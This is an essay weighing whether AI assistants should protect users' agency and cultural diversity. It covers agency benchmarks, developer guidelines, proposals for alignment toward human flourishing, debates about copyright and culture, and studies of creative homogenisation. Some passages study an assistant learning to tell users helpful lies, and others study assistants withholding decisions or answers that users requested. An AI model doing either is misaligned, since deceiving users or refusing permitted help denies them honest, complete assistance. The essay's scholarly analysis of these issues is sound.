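The tests are all in English and consist of a single exchange, so they can't detect a slow change in what someone wants. They also score each answer separately, so a model could get full marks while helping a million people in the same style. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to train models to raise the scores. The tested models are now old, so the results are better evidence that support for agency varies than of how current assistants behave.

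### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can give someone the code they ask for without teaching them to write it.

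Anthropic also asks Claude to consider its effect on society. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have a far greater effect than one person doing the same, and Anthropic wants it to be wary of reducing the world's diversity. This concern is unusually similar to the problem of the writing assistant. But Claude usually sees only one conversation at a time, so it couldn't tell if a million users were starting to sound alike.

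OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, directs the company's models to have no agenda of their own and to help users make their own decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance that the models should respect users' real-world ties and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

These documents make agency an explicit aim of two of the largest developers, and outsiders can hold the companies to what they have published. But the documents are statements of intent, and a model may not follow them. *HumanAgencyBench* can't show whether Anthropic's new constitution worked, because all the models it tested were released before the constitution.

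### Training for a good life

*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 proposal, would go beyond such guidance and make human flourishing a goal of training and testing. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare current alignment research to the work of twentieth-century psychologists, who learned a great deal about treating depression and anxiety before they studied what makes a life go well. Alignment researchers have likewise concentrated on stopping models from doing harm, but a model can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or waste their time.

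Some supporters of building protection into AI systems picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape. Safety training pushes the model away from regions known to be bad, but leaves it anywhere in a wide area that is merely not unsafe. These supporters would also give the model regions to move towards, such as behaviour that supports good relationships or a sense of purpose. They hope this would also prevent some harms that developers now fix one at a time, often after the damage has begun.

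Cultures disagree about what a good life is, so the proposal leaves the choice to users. They could choose an assistant that follows instructions exactly or one that holds them to their long-term plans. An aspiring novelist might tell her assistant to refuse to write her chapters, even if she later asks it to. The paper calls this "consented guidance" and contrasts it with goals that experts impose.

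*Positive Alignment* sets out a research agenda and does not claim to offer a full solution. Researchers can already measure life satisfaction and relationships in surveys, but it's much harder to tell from a conversation whether an assistant improved someone's life.

### More varied suggestions

Other researchers work directly on making models' answers more varied. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, which leads models to repeat typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues counter this by asking the model for several answers, with an estimated probability for each, instead of one. In creative writing, outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting.

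Developers usually train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a preferred answer that is good but rare and a rejected one that is poor but common. With this method, the variety of the model's stories rose by 74.6%, and their quality stayed close to that of standard training.

Both methods show that narrow output results partly from how developers train and prompt their models. But the figures cover what the models produced, not what people choose to keep. If everyone sees the same eight varied drafts in the same order and accepts the first, the extra variety is lost.

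If the system shuffled the drafts and each user accepted the first one, variety among users would return to 3 bits, even though nobody had chosen more actively than before. That might satisfy someone who cares mainly about variety, but it would do very little for human authorship. A developer who wanted people to choose for themselves might have to ask users for their own ideas before showing any drafts, which would take users more time.

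### Protecting people from what they ask for

Some of this protection looks paternalistic. In the *HumanAgencyBench* test on important decisions, the user asks the model to decide for her, giving reasons such as stress, and the model scores well if it leaves the decision to her. An adult who wants a straight answer might reasonably feel that the model has limited her agency by withholding one.

*Positive Alignment* replies that help isn't paternalistic if the user has authorised it and can choose a different kind of assistant. This works for the novelist who asked her assistant to be strict, but less well for a default setting she never noticed or for a teenager whose parents chose the setting. It also doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow when the novelist begs for the chapter she earlier told it not to write. One sensible arrangement would let her cancel the instruction,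 with the change taking effect the next morning.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) warn in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that if developers rewarded an assistant only for good results, it could learn to tell helpful lies. A false compliment might keep a beginner writing, and an exaggerated warning might make someone drop a bad business plan. The paper therefore treats honesty as a rule that no good outcome can override. An assistant may choose its emphasis and timing with care, as a good doctor does, but it may not invent facts for the user's benefit. This rule protects against paternalism better than good intentions do, though careful emphasis can also steer people a great deal.

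### Customers who would rather have the other assistant

Building in protection may also lose companies sales. Kazeev and Phan expect people who want a sales pitch to abandon an assistant that scolds them for asking. As a compromise, they propose holding the assistant to a somewhat higher standard than the surrounding society's, so that it writes the persuasive pitch but won't invent a customer testimonial. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise accept that some users will prefer assistants that score lower on their tests. They suggest that commercial incentives may help explain why newer Claude models scored so much lower on social boundaries, but they have no direct evidence of this.

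Defenders can reply that supporting agency doesn't always annoy people. Participants who tried Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant preferred the version that interrupted them less. A clarifying question can save a user from reading three pages about the wrong thing. Customers are more likely to resist when the benefit comes later, as with a student who has an essay due tonight, or when it goes to somebody else. Yang and colleagues' joint objective is a small example of the second case, because it helped the bystander but left the user worse off.

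### Who would set the terms

A few private companies would decide how these protections work. According to *Positive Alignment*, over a billion people use standalone AI platforms each month. When a company decides what counts as healthy reliance or a balanced view, it sets a rule for more people than most legislatures do, and none of those people voted for it. Even a measure that avoids defining a good life leaves engineers with decisions to make, such as what value to give ξ in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

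*Positive Alignment* shares this concern. It proposes public constitutions, models that communities can adapt, and many separate centres of oversight, so that no single institution controls moral questions for everyone. AI assistants would then vary more between communities. A Welsh school board, for example, could set different defaults from a Texan church. People could also challenge rules more locally.

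The proposal still needs someone with the power to make companies share control, and most of the likely candidates are governments. Companies also can't stay neutral on agency, because even an assistant with no policy on reliance affects how much people rely on it. This is a good reason for companies to publish their choices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but a much weaker reason to let them make those choices alone.

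### Whether this is still alignment

Much of this work could count as alignment. In the *HumanAgencyBench* test on learning, a student asks the model to guide her without explaining the answer directly, and the typical model gives the answer anyway. This is an ordinary failure to do what the user intended. According to the paper, four of the six behaviours tested tend to fit with following instructions. Only deferring important decisions and maintaining social boundaries regularly require a model to resist what the user asks.

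Protecting bystanders goes beyond intent alignment but fits the social alignment that Korinek and Balwit describe, which considers people other than the operator. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would usually follow instructions, because people can attain more goals when they can predict how it will respond. But it doesn't try to do what its user wants, so it isn't aligned with her in Christiano's sense, even when it behaves as she hoped.

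The design that departs most clearly from what users ask for is an assistant that protects variety. Suppose a woman asks for the clearest possible version of a letter, and the assistant gives her the second clearest because thousands of other people already have the first. She gets slightly less than she asked for, to protect a culture she may never have thought about. A developer could tell her this and let her turn the setting off, but if enough users turned it off, letters would become more alike again.

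## The view that culture needs no special protection from AI

The woman who asked for the clearest possible letter could fairly object that she isn't responsible for the variety of other people's prose, and some critics of cultural protection would agree. They think people should use whatever tools they like, and that change alone doesn't harm a culture. Many others accept that AI may do some damage but think existing law can deal with it.

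### Old fears about new tools

Noble and McSherry (2026), lawyers at the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), point out in *EFF to Courts* that several earlier technologies did not cause the disasters people feared. Portrait painters feared the camera. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa predicted that the gramophone and the player piano would destroy composition, and in the 1980s Hollywood's chief lobbyist compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler. Noble and McSherry say the camera in fact revived portraiture, because it let many more people make pictures, and gave rise to photojournalism.

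Cultures have also gained from borrowing. Tomatoes came to Italy from the Americas, so a council protecting Italian cooking from foreign ingredients in 1550 would have kept them out.

The EFF's version simplifies the history, though. Sousa also worried that people would stop singing and playing at home, and that fear proved more accurate. American piano production peaked around 1909 and had collapsed by the early 1930s, though radio and the Depression were partly to blame. Congress also listened to Sousa. In 1909 it gave composers a royalty on mechanical copies of their music, including piano rolls, which helped somewhat to keep composition going after the gramophone arrived.

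### People who work differently

AI lets more people make art. A retired bus driver who can't read music could hum a tune and hear an orchestral version that evening. A novelist with severe dyslexia could have an AI assistant rewrite her sentences while she concentrates on the plot.

Rules about what counts as human work can shut such people out. The Authors Guild's seal doesn't allow AI to rewrite whole sentences, so the dyslexic novelist couldn't use it, whereas a novelist whose human editor rewrote whole sentences presumably could. She can do without a voluntary seal, but she would lose much more if a law used the same definition to decide who gets grants or copyright.

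A definition also gives power to whoever applies it. The legal scholar Madhavi Sunder, in *Cultural Dissent* (2001), lists disputes within communities over who speaks for them. For example, some Orthodox Jews challenge the authenticity of Reform Judaism, and some Pueblo Indians call their leaders' rules sexist. If teenagers used AI to write songs in their grandmothers' language, a law that protected authentic culture might let the elders decide that the songs weren't authentic.

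### The charge of protectionism

Protectionism shelters existing producers at the expense of customers and newcomers. Noble and McSherry think that using copyright to restrict AI would do this by helping publishers and other gatekeepers more than individual artists. In a later article, *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (2026), they add that narrowing fair use would affect people who aren't parties to the lawsuits, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in September 2026, expects that a ruling against AI training would also endanger search engines and book scanning.

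The legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong warns that the law could protect human-made work so much that society loses some of AI's benefits, though he leaves room for some legal changes. In *The risk of overprotecting human content creators* (The Straits Times, 2026), he imagines two designers who produce essentially the same advertising image. One spends four hours developing, drawing and revising it. The other has AI generate several concepts, then spends an hour selecting one and reworking it.

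It is hard to see why a client or the public should place more value on the image that took four hours. American copyright law doesn't protect a work just because it took many hours to make, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1991 in a case about a telephone directory. A court that wanted to treat the images differently would also have to investigate how each designer worked, because the images wouldn't show it.

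But Cheong's example assumes that the images are the same. If a thousand designers started from AI's concepts, their advertisements might become more alike, as the metaphors in Dong and Yakura's experiment did. The example is a good argument against paying for effort, but it doesn't show what happens to variety when most designers switch to AI.

New rules can also entrench the largest AI companies. California's bill AB 412 would make developers identify the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the EFF argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody could comply properly, since the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works. Licensing fees could have a similar effect. If a licence cost $100 a book, half a million books would cost $50 million, which OpenAI could afford but a university lab building a Latvian language model probably couldn't. Lawmakers could reduce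 this problem by exempting small developers, as the EU does for research bodies.

Leaving the law unchanged also favours incumbents, in this case the AI companies that have already trained on the material. A better test of protectionism is whether newcomers can qualify for the protection. A film by a first-time film-maker in Riga counts towards the EU's 30% quota on the same terms as one by an old studio, but payment for past training goes only to people who already own material.

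### The technology industry's case

The technology industry wants Europe to keep its existing rules. When the European Parliament voted on a non-binding report about AI and copyright in March 2026, the AI policy lead at the industry group CCIA Europe said the EU needed to enforce the laws it already had instead of adding complexity, according to Brussels Signal (2026).

CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) gives the fuller argument. It asks the European Commission to keep the exception that allows commercial AI training unless copyright owners opt out, and to reject compulsory licensing. It argues that owners and developers are already making deals and that copyright should not become "an industry subsidy". It cites a consultancy's finding that restricting training to public-domain material could halve a model's performance in complex reasoning.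 The same consultancy estimates that weakening the exception would cost Europe up to €600 billion a year.

The reasoning figure has little bearing on licensing, because a licensing scheme would let developers use modern works if they paid. A test with only public-domain material comes closer to measuring the effect of a ban. CCIA Europe argues more persuasively that compulsory arbitration could benefit intermediaries more than creators, since record companies and publishers often hold the rights.

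Cultural organisations want more from the state. *An industrial policy for culture in Europe* (2026), by IMPALA, an association of independent music companies, warns that "sameness" narrows ideas and values as well as art. Culture Action Europe's *Recommendations for the AI Strategy for the Cultural and Creative Sectors* call for an approach to AI based on cultural rights. IMPALA's members would gain from such policies and technology companies would gain from their absence, so it makes more sense to judge both sides by their arguments than by their motives.

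### One culture or many fragments

An older dispute in political philosophy is about what people need from a culture. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, argued one side in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He starts from the liberal belief that people should be free to choose how to live. He argues that to choose well, people need options and some idea of what those options mean, and that their culture supplies both. A girl can hope to become a village doctor or a nun only if the people around her recognise those as ways to live.

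Nobody chooses the culture they grow up in. If a culture is weak because a majority outnumbers its members, Kymlicka thinks justice may require special rights, such as language rights or self-government, to correct their disadvantage.

Kymlicka doesn't want to stop cultures from changing. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, which looks back on his first book, he restates his distinction between a culture's structure, which deserves protection from outside threats, and its character, which its members must be free to change. Quebec, for example, went from a rural, conservative society to an urban, liberal one while its national identity grew stronger, according to *Societal Culture* (1998), a set of course notes on his work. Kymlicka concedes that he never drew the line between structure and character precisely, and that his argument may not hold for very small cultures.

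He uses "culture" to mean something like a nation, with its own language, history and institutions. His argument can therefore support protection for Welsh, but it offers little to jazz musicians or novelists as such. It also doesn't require the options to be made by people. If an AI system wrote good Welsh novels and taught chemistry in Welsh, Welsh speakers could do more in their own language.

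Kymlicka's argument depends on who controls the change. Ashcroft (2013), in *Culture, Context and Equality*, reads him as wanting a culture's nature to result from its own members' choices and not the majority's. Welsh speakers who adopt AI because they like it are changing their culture's character, which Kymlicka would allow. If a developer trains a model mostly on English text and Welsh schools have no alternative, children may learn another culture's assumptions from material written in Welsh. That looks more like an outside threat, and it would justify giving Welsh institutions some say over the model.

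The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied to Kymlicka in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). Waldron based his view of the modern self on the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrated mixture and impurity. Someone in San Francisco may have Irish ancestors, eat Chinese food, listen to Verdi and practise Buddhist meditation. Waldron grants that each of these needs a cultural meaning, but denies that they must all get it from the same culture. He argues that people need cultural materials but can build a life from parts of different cultures.

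Waldron also thinks that attempts to preserve a culture usually preserve one favoured version of it, and so damage its ability to adapt. He warns that close-knit communities can keep old hatreds as well as traditions.

Kymlicka answered that the man in San Francisco does live within one culture, because English-speaking American society is varied enough to include Verdi and meditation, and its language and institutions make them available to him. Ashcroft doubts that Kymlicka can defend this position without making his core claims untenable or giving up what makes his theory liberal.

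Waldron's argument gives no obvious reason to object if machines supply the new cultural fragments. A fragment is useful if someone can build it into her life, so a song from an AI model could be as useful as one from Naples. But the argument assumes that fragments come from many different places. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* cites Waldron to support the claim that people can fully evaluate their values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. If the same three models supplied stories and advice everywhere, someone could choose among thousands of fragments without meeting a serious alternative to her own outlook. Waldron's view therefore gives some reason to care if AI makes all cultures alike, though it gives no reason to shield any particular culture from AI.

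The political theorist Alan Patten later gave an account of culture that makes this worry easier to state. He was answering the charge that defenders of minority rights treat cultures as fixed and uniform. He identifies a culture by the shared institutions and practices that formed its members, who may disagree about almost everything. On that account, children in Cardiff and Nairobi who grew up with the same AI tutor would share part of what formed them, even if it taught them in different languages.

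### When a few models supply everyone

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the best-known case that cultural exchange is good for variety. *Creative Destruction* (2002), his book on the subject, argues that trade makes societies more alike but gives the people in each one more to choose from. Paris and Tokyo resemble each other more than they did in 1800, and a resident of either can now eat sushi and hear Debussy. Cowen adds that many traditions that look pure grew out of contact with other cultures. Trinidad's steel bands made their drums from oil barrels, and Navajo weavers borrowed patterns from Spanish Mexico.

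Suppose ten villages each have one style of song:

| What happens | Styles in all the villages together | Styles each village can hear |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 10 | 1 |
| Trade, and every style survives | 10 | 10 |
| Trade, and four styles die out | 6 | 6 |
| AI models then supply nearly all the music, in three styles | 3 | 3 |

Even after four styles have died out, each villager has six times as much choice as in isolation. Cowen would count that as a gain for the listeners, though he accepts that contact can also destroy the shared outlook that a society's art grew from. In the last row, villagers still have more choice than in isolation, but only half as much as just before AI arrived.

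The numbers are invented, and AI might not narrow the styles. But Cowen's result doesn't automatically apply to AI, because the large gain in this example came from opening closed villages, and most AI users already live in open ones. AI could still widen their choice through translation. A Finnish reader might enjoy a Tamil novel that no publisher would have paid to translate, which is the kind of exchange Cowen has in mind.

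A few suppliers can still offer many styles. One supermarket can stock food from fifty countries, and one model can imitate hundreds of writers. But a supermarket buys from farmers who keep growing different things, whereas selling AI-generated songs may leave fewer people making the music that later models would learn from. Cowen's argument therefore applies well to AI that helps people find each other's work, and much less well to AI that replaces it.

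### Makers and consent

Critics of the hands-off view reply that earlier tools still needed human makers. Photography put many painters of portrait miniatures out of work, but it also created new jobs for people, such as war photography. AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Defenders can answer that nearly everything AI makes today begins with a person's request. That is true, but the request can involve very little thought. If a service generated another song whenever a listener pressed "skip", nobody would need to have a musical idea.

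Consent is harder to assess. *Barry's criticisms of multiculturalism*, a set of teaching notes, summarises the political philosopher Brian Barry's view that giving up one's culture is bad only under certain conditions, such as when people are forced to do it. Nobody forces people to use AI, but their consent means less if AI has already changed what they want. This is the reflexivity problem that worries Sahoo.

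Defenders of this view can answer that voters' preferences have been shaped too. If that were enough to invalidate consent, a vote for a protective law would be no better evidence of consent than the purchase of an AI song.

Critics have a stronger case if they ask whether people reached the change through debate. People in Quebec debated theirs for years, in newspapers, in elections and at home. An assistant's tone can change overnight in a software update, and users may never see the old and new versions side by side. This is a reason to keep alternatives available, but it doesn't show that everyone who is happy with the new version is mistaken.

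### No protection, or no new protection

Few of the people who oppose new rules think that culture needs no protection at all. Cowen and Waldron both wrote long before today's AI systems. Even CCIA Europe supports machine-readable opt-outs and accepts that laws outside copyright, such as personality rights, can deal with digital copies of people. The EFF wants courts to preserve fair use, which is part of copyright law. Davidson would let aligned AI take over many decisions, but people can oppose a cultural quota without sharing that view.

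The political theorist Chandran Kukathas comes closer to rejecting protection altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kymlicka's special rights with Kukathas's view that the state should leave cultural groups alone. The groups would have freedom of association, and their members would be free to leave. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds a more moderate view. According to the introduction to the collection *Multiculturalism* (1994), he thinks democracies owe members of minority cultures equal rights of association and freedom from discrimination, but do not guarantee any culture's survival. In his view, preserving cultures like endangered species would deprive the cultures of vitality and their members of the freedom to reject them.

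These claims need different evidence. Someone who thinks no protection is necessary has to show that people will keep what they value on their own, or that what disappears wasn't worth keeping. Someone who relies on general law can admit a serious loss, but has to name a law that covers it. For example, competition law might stop the only two makers of music models from merging, but it couldn't stop their models from producing similar songs if the companies stayed separate.

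Existing law also goes beyond general law, because it includes special protections for culture such as the EU's 30% quota, arts grants and public broadcasters. Most governments introduced these before anyone worried about AI. A government could refuse new rules and still keep these protections, but it would have to abolish them if it refused all special treatment. I think the case against new restrictions is much stronger than the case for abolishing existing protections, because a grant to a theatre doesn't stop anyone from using AI.

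*Cultural Success*, a paper on minority rights, observes that people attached to a culture naturally want it to flourish. That wish doesn't by itself give them a right to its success. For a village choir, fair conditions might mean an affordable hall and a music teacher in the local school. If the choir had both and still closed because its members preferred singing with AI at home, an opponent of special protection would accept the result. A supporter of protection would want to know whether the village's children had ever heard the choir.

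## Does AI displace human creators and make culture more uniform?

AI systems now produce a large share of new music and online writing, but a much smaller share of what people hear and read. Some freelance writers, illustrators and translators have lost work to AI. In experiments, people who take ideas from the same AI model tend to produce more similar work. This effect is small on average, and some ways of using AI avoid it or even add variety.

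### Uploads and audiences

The streaming service Deezer checks new tracks for signs of AI generation. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks got 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, about three in every thousand streams would be a real person playing AI music.

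Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so people may well hear more of them on other services. Deezer (2026) looked at more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and found that nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such tracks. One track among hundreds makes up very little of a person's listening, but many people evidently have AI music in their playlists without knowing it.

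Online writing shows a similar gap. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles through three AI detectors. The share that was mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that growth stopped because such articles do badly in search. In an earlier Graphite study, people had written 86% of the articles in top Google results, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*.

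| | AI share of new material | AI share of what reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, including fraudulent ones |
| English-language web articles | About 50% | 14% of top Google results in 2025 |

Neither Graphite figure measures readership. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that many writers now use AI for part of an article, which makes any division into human and AI articles rather rough.

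Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 10% of 10,000 sampled English-language webpages of every kind and age showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew's detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake, so false alarms explain only a small part of the total.

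Books are harder to count because most of their text isn't freely available. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books released each year roughly tripled after language models became widely available, and that the average new book was used less than before. This fits the pattern in music, where production has grown much faster than listening.

Sahoo's production score is based on people's attention, not the number of works. By that standard, AI has displaced far fewer musicians than the upload figures suggest. But creators can lose income even if audiences rarely choose AI work, because many creators earn part of their living from work that audiences barely notice, such as product descriptions and stock pictures.

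### Work and income

Some of the best measurements of displacement come from online freelance marketplaces, which record jobs and pay. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the marketplace Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as copywriters and proofreaders, with those whose work it couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the second group, and a strong record with past clients did not protect freelancers from these losses.

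In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu used job advertisements to measure demand for freelancers. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and programming jobs had fallen by 21% relative to jobs that depend more on manual work. Advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators appeared. These drops are larger than those on Upwork, but the two studies measured different things, and a copywriter who loses one kind of job may find another.

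Employees seem to have fared better than freelancers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official pay records through 2024. Across 11 occupations, including journalism and marketing, they found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. An employer can give a journalist other work, whereas a client can stop hiring a freelancer. All three studies cover the first couple of years after ChatGPT's release, when AI was much weaker than it is now.

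Creators report larger losses. When the Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In Clementine Collett's 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, 39% said AI had already reduced their income. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such surveys, and they can't always tell why a client stopped hiring them. The surveys therefore can't reliably show how common these losses are, although the marketplace data show that they are real.

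The most widely quoted figures are forecasts. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a study estimating that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, which Deezer says could amount to €4 billion. UNESCO's 2026 report on cultural policy gives a similar figure for music. The revenue at risk may not all be lost, and CISAC's members have an interest in stronger copyright. The forecast could still come true, but genuine listening to AI music on Deezer would have to grow enormously before it took a quarter of streaming income.

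### How researchers measure uniformity

Most studies start by turning each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists, A and B, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The average similarity across every pair in a set measures how alike its members are.

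Suppose three people write short stories about the sea, first alone and then with an idea from the same AI model. Readers rate each story out of 10.

| Writer | Alone | Rating | With an AI idea | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | A smuggler learns to read | 5 | A smuggler finds a map to sunken treasure | 7 |
| Ben | A ship's cook falls out with his brother | 6 | A ship's cook finds a treasure map in a barrel | 7 |
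| Carla | A whale follows a ferry | 4 | A whale leads a ferry to sunken treasure | 6 |

Each writer's story is better and gets a higher rating, but a reader who buys all three gets three stories about treasure hunts. If the similarities between the three pairs of stories were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 before and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 afterwards, the average similarity would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

Embeddings are better at detecting a shared subject than a shared rhythm or sense of humour. Different embedding models also give different scores, so a similarity of 0.4 in one study may not mean the same as 0.4 in another.

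### Experiments with AI ideas

Much of the later research follows the design of *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which nearly 300 writers each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

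In Doshi and Hauser's study, stories by writers who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher could develop the story. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma.

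Generative AI makes creative work more alike on average, but the effect across studies is smaller than the debate might suggest. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If scores for how closely a work resembles its peers followed a bell curve, a work made with AI would score higher than one made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

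Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker for open exercises such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, though there are few studies of this. The studies also included little music composition, so the result is weak evidence about songs.

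AI can also make cultures more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. Half saw AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing closer to American writing in both style and subject. For a favourite food or festival, the system might suggest pizza or Christmas. Indian participants accepted more suggestions than Americans but also had to correct more of them, so they saved less time.

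This is fairly close to the hypothetical writing assistant with a million users. Another study is closer, because it kept people's ideas and changed only their wording. In *The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three AI models rewrite thousands of human-written texts. The meaning hardly changed in 87% of cases, but variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21–50%. Computer models were also about six percentage points less accurate at inferring authors' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts.

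The three models are now old, and asking a model to rewrite a whole text tends to produce more changes than asking it to correct one. Still, the study shows that an assistant can make people's styles more alike while leaving their meaning almost unchanged, and each user could easily miss this.

### Models that resemble each other

People could avoid some of this by using different models, but only if the models give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the similarity between one model's answers to the same request usually averaged above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from about 0.71 to 0.82.

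People produce more varied work than AI models do. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. As Dolan describes, a typical chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Models from the same company resembled each other most, according to PsyPost. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

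Answers from different companies' models have become more similar, though they still differ. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In one test, the models had to think of unusual uses for ordinary objects such as a shoe. The average distance between answers from different companies' models (1 minus their cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

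Patel and colleagues call the findings preliminary. In the objects test, they compared each model's list of uses as a whole, so the lists may have grown more alike partly because models now format their answers the same way. Even so, later models have not become more varied on their own.

Giving a model different personas doesn't solve the problem either. Dong and Yakura created an AI persona for every writer in their metaphor experiment, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the most varied set of AI metaphors in fluent English was less varied than those of people who had taken ideas from AI. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the variety of people working alone. Raising the randomness setting helped up to a point, after which one model began to produce gibberish.

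### After people stop using AI

A temporary effect would matter less than a lasting one. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 Chinese university students for a month. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks from day 2 to day 6, and the others never used it. Everyone worked without AI on days 1, 7 and 30.

Participants who used ChatGPT did better while they had it, but their advantage largely disappeared once they lost it. Their answers, however, remained more alike than those of the other group. On the first day, average similarity was 0.35 among those who would later use ChatGPT and 0.36 among the others. On day 30, when everyone thought of uses for a sponge, it was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others.

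The result is worrying, but the experiment was small. A few students who remembered similar ideas could raise the average noticeably, and the day 30 test used only one object. *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, a larger 2026 paper by the same group, also reports that similarity persists after people stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found some support for a lasting effect across several studies but call the evidence preliminary.

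### AI's favourite words

If AI changes how people think or speak, the change should show up in ordinary language. Pew Research Center found that the use of words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve", "interplay" and "testament", more than doubled on English-language webpages between January 2023 and January 2026. But AI wrote some of those pages, so the increase doesn't show that people have changed how they write.

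The timing is also odd, because about two thirds of the increase came in the first half of 2023, when the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose only from 1.6% to 2.8%. The extra AI pages could explain the jump on their own only if roughly one in twelve of the words on them were words that AI favours. A change in the mix of pages in the archive probably explains part of it.

Speech is better evidence, because people usually have to choose their own words. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed over 700,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers' use of words it uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly above the expected trend. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with AI's help, though this is less likely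 in conversational podcasts.

Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek tried to deal with that problem by studying only unscripted podcasts about science and technology. Most of the AI-favoured words they studied became more common after 2022, but their synonyms showed no such trend. Growing interest in the subjects these words describe would probably have made both more common, so the comparison makes AI a more likely cause.

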